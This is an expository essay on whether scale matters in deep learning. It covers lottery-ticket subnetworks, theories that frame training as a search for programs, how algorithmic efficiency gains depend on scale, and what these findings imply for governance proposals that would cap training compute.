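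The small-model results on algorithms don't extend to factual knowledge. An algorithm is compact because one rule covers a huge number of cases, whereas knowing one person's birthplace rarely helps to work out another's. So a network with a few dozen parameters can add, but no training method will fit an encyclopedia into it. This limit matters less if the model can look things up. A small model with a search engine may need to store few facts, though it still has to know enough to search for the right thing and understand what it finds.

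### Lottery tickets and the search for programs

A small program may also be easier to find with a large network. The best-known evidence is the lottery ticket experiment that Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin published in 2018. They trained an image classifier, removed its smallest weights, reset the rest to their original random values and trained the network again. The smaller network, often less than a fifth of the original size, could match the accuracy of the full one. When they gave it new random values, it learned more slowly and was less accurate.

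The small network had been capable of the task, but it needed a lucky start. A large network contains many smaller ones, so it is more likely to include a lucky one. Suppose a small network succeeds from one random start in 20. If a large network contained 100 independent copies, at least one would have a good start 99.4% of the time. Real subnetworks overlap and interfere with each other, so this calculation only illustrates the idea. The original method requires training the large network before identifying the lucky subnetwork. In larger networks, researchers later found that they often had to reset the weights to values from early in training, so the initial random weights did not fully explain the subnetwork's success.

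Some researchers place this within a broader theory, in which deep learning is a search for simple programs that explain the data. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal version of this search, which considers every program consistent with the data and gives shorter ones more weight. No computer can carry it out, but these researchers suggest that gradient descent does something roughly similar with a feasible amount of computation. In their account, extra parameters enlarge the range of programs a network can reach, while a bias toward simple solutions keeps the network from merely storing the examples.

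Grokking is one piece of evidence for this. Another is a 2017 experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained the same image classifiers on correct labels and on random ones. The networks fitted both, which showed that they could memorize the training data. They still generalized well from the correct labels, so something in training had favored a rule when one was available.

Critics find the theory either too obvious or too vague. They argue that programs are functions, so looking for a program that fits the data is a form of curve fitting, and that researchers have long expected networks to build answers from reusable parts. Supporters reply that most curve-fitting methods choose from a narrow family of functions, while neural networks can represent almost any efficient computation. They admit that they lack two essential pieces: a definition of "program" for weights that can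 change continuously, and an explanation of how gradient descent finds a good program among so many.

The evidence is mixed on whether size helps training find an algorithm. More runs of the Neural GPU generalized when the network had more filters, up to a point, and trained adders have so far needed more parameters than hand-coded ones. But Cho and colleagues' six-layer adders typically did slightly worse than shallower ones, and Nikankin and colleagues found a collection of heuristics where a simple program would have done better. A preference for simplicity may exist but be too weak to produce the exact algorithm.

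### Very large networks and very little text

Branwen draws a bolder conclusion in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. People learn from much less text than language models do, although by a very loose estimate the brain has the equivalent of 100 trillion parameters. Branwen suspects that language models generalize less well than people because they settle too early on solutions that rely on memorized details.

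The proposed remedy is a network with at least 10 trillion parameters, and possibly over 100 trillion, trained on only about 100 million words of varied text. Its learning rate would repeatedly rise to a high value and fall again, to move the network away from solutions that only memorize. The network might appear to be failing for most of training. If it eventually found more general procedures, researchers could remove most of its parameters and keep a much smaller model.

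One pass through the text would take fairly little compute. At 1.3 tokens per word, a 100-trillion-parameter network would need about 8 × 10²² operations, so seven or eight passes would take as much compute as training Chinchilla. But the modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied grokked after about 10,000 passes, and that many passes here would take over 1,000 times as much compute as Chinchilla. Branwen hopes that the unusual learning rates would make grokking much quicker.

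Nobody has tested this at the proposed size. The closest evidence comes from two small-scale experiments. Jolicoeur-Martineau's puzzle network did worse with more layers when trained on only 1,000 puzzles, and Song and Ye found that larger networks were more likely to memorize before they generalized. Neither experiment used Branwen's training schedule. Branwen suggests a smaller trial on arithmetic, which would train small models with and without the schedule, test them only on the hardest 0.1% of problems, and check whether models trained with the schedule improve faster with scale. Researchers could then inspect the weights to see whether the models had learned a real addition algorithm, as Zhong and colleagues did.

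### Improvements that pay off at large scale

The dispute also concerns where past progress came from. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of language-modeling performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. If those savings applied equally to small models, better algorithms would have been a powerful substitute for size.

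Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most of the compute savings they could account for depend on scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

An advantage like this grows when one design has a better scaling exponent. If the reducible loss falls as C^−a for the new design and C^−b for the old, where C is compute, the saving grows in proportion to

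C^(a/b − 1)

If *a* is 25% larger than *b*, for example, 10,000 times more compute makes the saving ten times larger. Newer transformer components, such as better activation functions, saved about the same fraction of compute at every size tested.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023.

| Improvement | Times less compute needed |
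|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 |
| Chinchilla's balance between size and data | 3.7 |
| Other changes | 2.6 |
| All together | About 3,360 |

At 10¹⁶ operations, the total saving may be only about 20-fold. A researcher with a small budget has therefore gained far less from a decade of new algorithms than a large company has. Small experiments can also miss an important idea, because its advantage may be slight or absent without much more compute.

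The figure of 352 is a very long extrapolation. Training a 29-million-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 10¹⁷ operations, roughly 130,000 times fewer than the 2023 level. Researchers have also put much more effort into tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might reduce the gap. Even if the estimates are accurate, they don't explain the factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and Ho's 22,000.

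Better data may fill some of that gap. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined seven model designs with seven public text collections, all from 2019 to 2025, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for the newest model design. Gundlach and colleagues could not have seen this effect because they did not vary the data.

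But Patel and Han warn against concluding that model design mattered little. Many changes kept very large training runs from breaking down, and savings measured in small runs don't include that benefit. Careful data selection may also matter more for small models, which have less capacity to learn well when some of the text is useless. The interference that Huang and colleagues observed between common and rare tasks would make a poor data mixture especially harmful to them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows for both explanations, better data and a handful of changes that help at scale.

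### What this means for limits on compute

If new algorithms need large training runs to be useful, a limit on those runs would also slow the gains from research on algorithms. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies this argument to proposals for slowing AI. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations. Its drafters assumed that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three every year, so after five years a run at the cap could achieve what once took 243 times as much compute. They therefore wanted to restrict research on algorithms too.

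Forethought, a research organization, estimates that better algorithms would have raised efficiency 155-fold over eight years if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. That is about 1.9-fold a year, or 23-fold over five years. Most of that gain came from the single switch to transformers, so progress in a typical year would have been slower. These estimates draw on larger figures than Gundlach and colleagues now give, but both imply that a cap on compute would last longer than its drafters feared and that the case for restricting research would be weaker.

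Slowing work on algorithms while training runs grow looks harder than the reverse. In the scenario *AI 2040*, the world does this as training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² operations by 2035. Forethought doubts that it would work, because a good algorithm becomes more obvious as runs get larger. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM, so someone would soon notice the difference.

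The argument assumes that newer training methods also depend on scale. Reinforcement learning probably does to some extent, because it reinforces a model's right answers, and a model that never produces one has nothing to reinforce. Forethought considers this dependence likely but acknowledges that no one has measured it conclusively.

A more serious objection is that researchers look for methods that suit their circumstances. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding about past algorithms but suggests that those algorithms may favor large scale because companies were increasing compute at the time. If compute were capped, many more people would look for methods that work within the limit. The rapid improvement of small networks on ARC puzzles in the past year suggests that such methods exist, at least for narrow tasks. Past progress may therefore understate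 how fast algorithms would improve if compute stopped growing.

Distillation creates another problem, because a small training run can draw on the outputs of existing large models. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker asked whether any particular amount of compute marks a change in risk. The DeepSeek results are a good reason to doubt that one does, since two models of the same size and with similar pretraining ended up with very different abilities.

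Small developers may also catch up eventually. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with small budgets close the gap as hardware and algorithms improve, and reports that scale-dependent progress would not change its results. Catching up requires some improvements to keep spreading beyond the leading companies.

### Recent progress and its causes

In 2025 some skeptics thought scaling had already reached diminishing returns. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus saw only a marginal improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5, according to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*. Results over the following year counted against that view. The best contest score on ARC-AGI-2, for example, rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in December 2026. *When will language models be good enough?* suggests that for some tasks, the past year's progress at the frontier may mainly let people put less effort into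 using the models, and that smaller open models may already be good enough. That would make the largest models less necessary for those tasks, but it wouldn't mean they had stopped improving.

Companies spent far more on compute during these years, so the record is evidence for scale in a broad sense. People who expected further investment to stop producing gains were wrong. But we can't tell from the record which part of the investment produced the gains, because newer models differed from older ones in their data, their training methods, how long they reasoned before answering, and the tools they could use. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) describes how the industry kept the word "scaling" while its meaning shifted from parameters to data, reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use.

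Steady trends don't separate these causes either. The research organization METR measures AI progress by how long people take to do the tasks that models can complete. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) note that this task length and training compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. They link the two through a model in which spending on compute also drives better algorithms. Their model is plausible, but any two quantities that grow at constant rates will appear to move together, whether or not one causes the other.

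Parameter count is the weakest single explanation for progress, since leading models became smaller after GPT-4 while their abilities kept improving. More computation can take the place of parameters. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports that when a model trains on the same data many times, running its layers more often works better than adding parameters, and that the best number of repetitions rises with the compute budget. Gao and colleagues had found something similar on ARC puzzles. Outsiders can't make such comparisons for the leading closed models, because the companies rarely disclose parameter counts or training methods.
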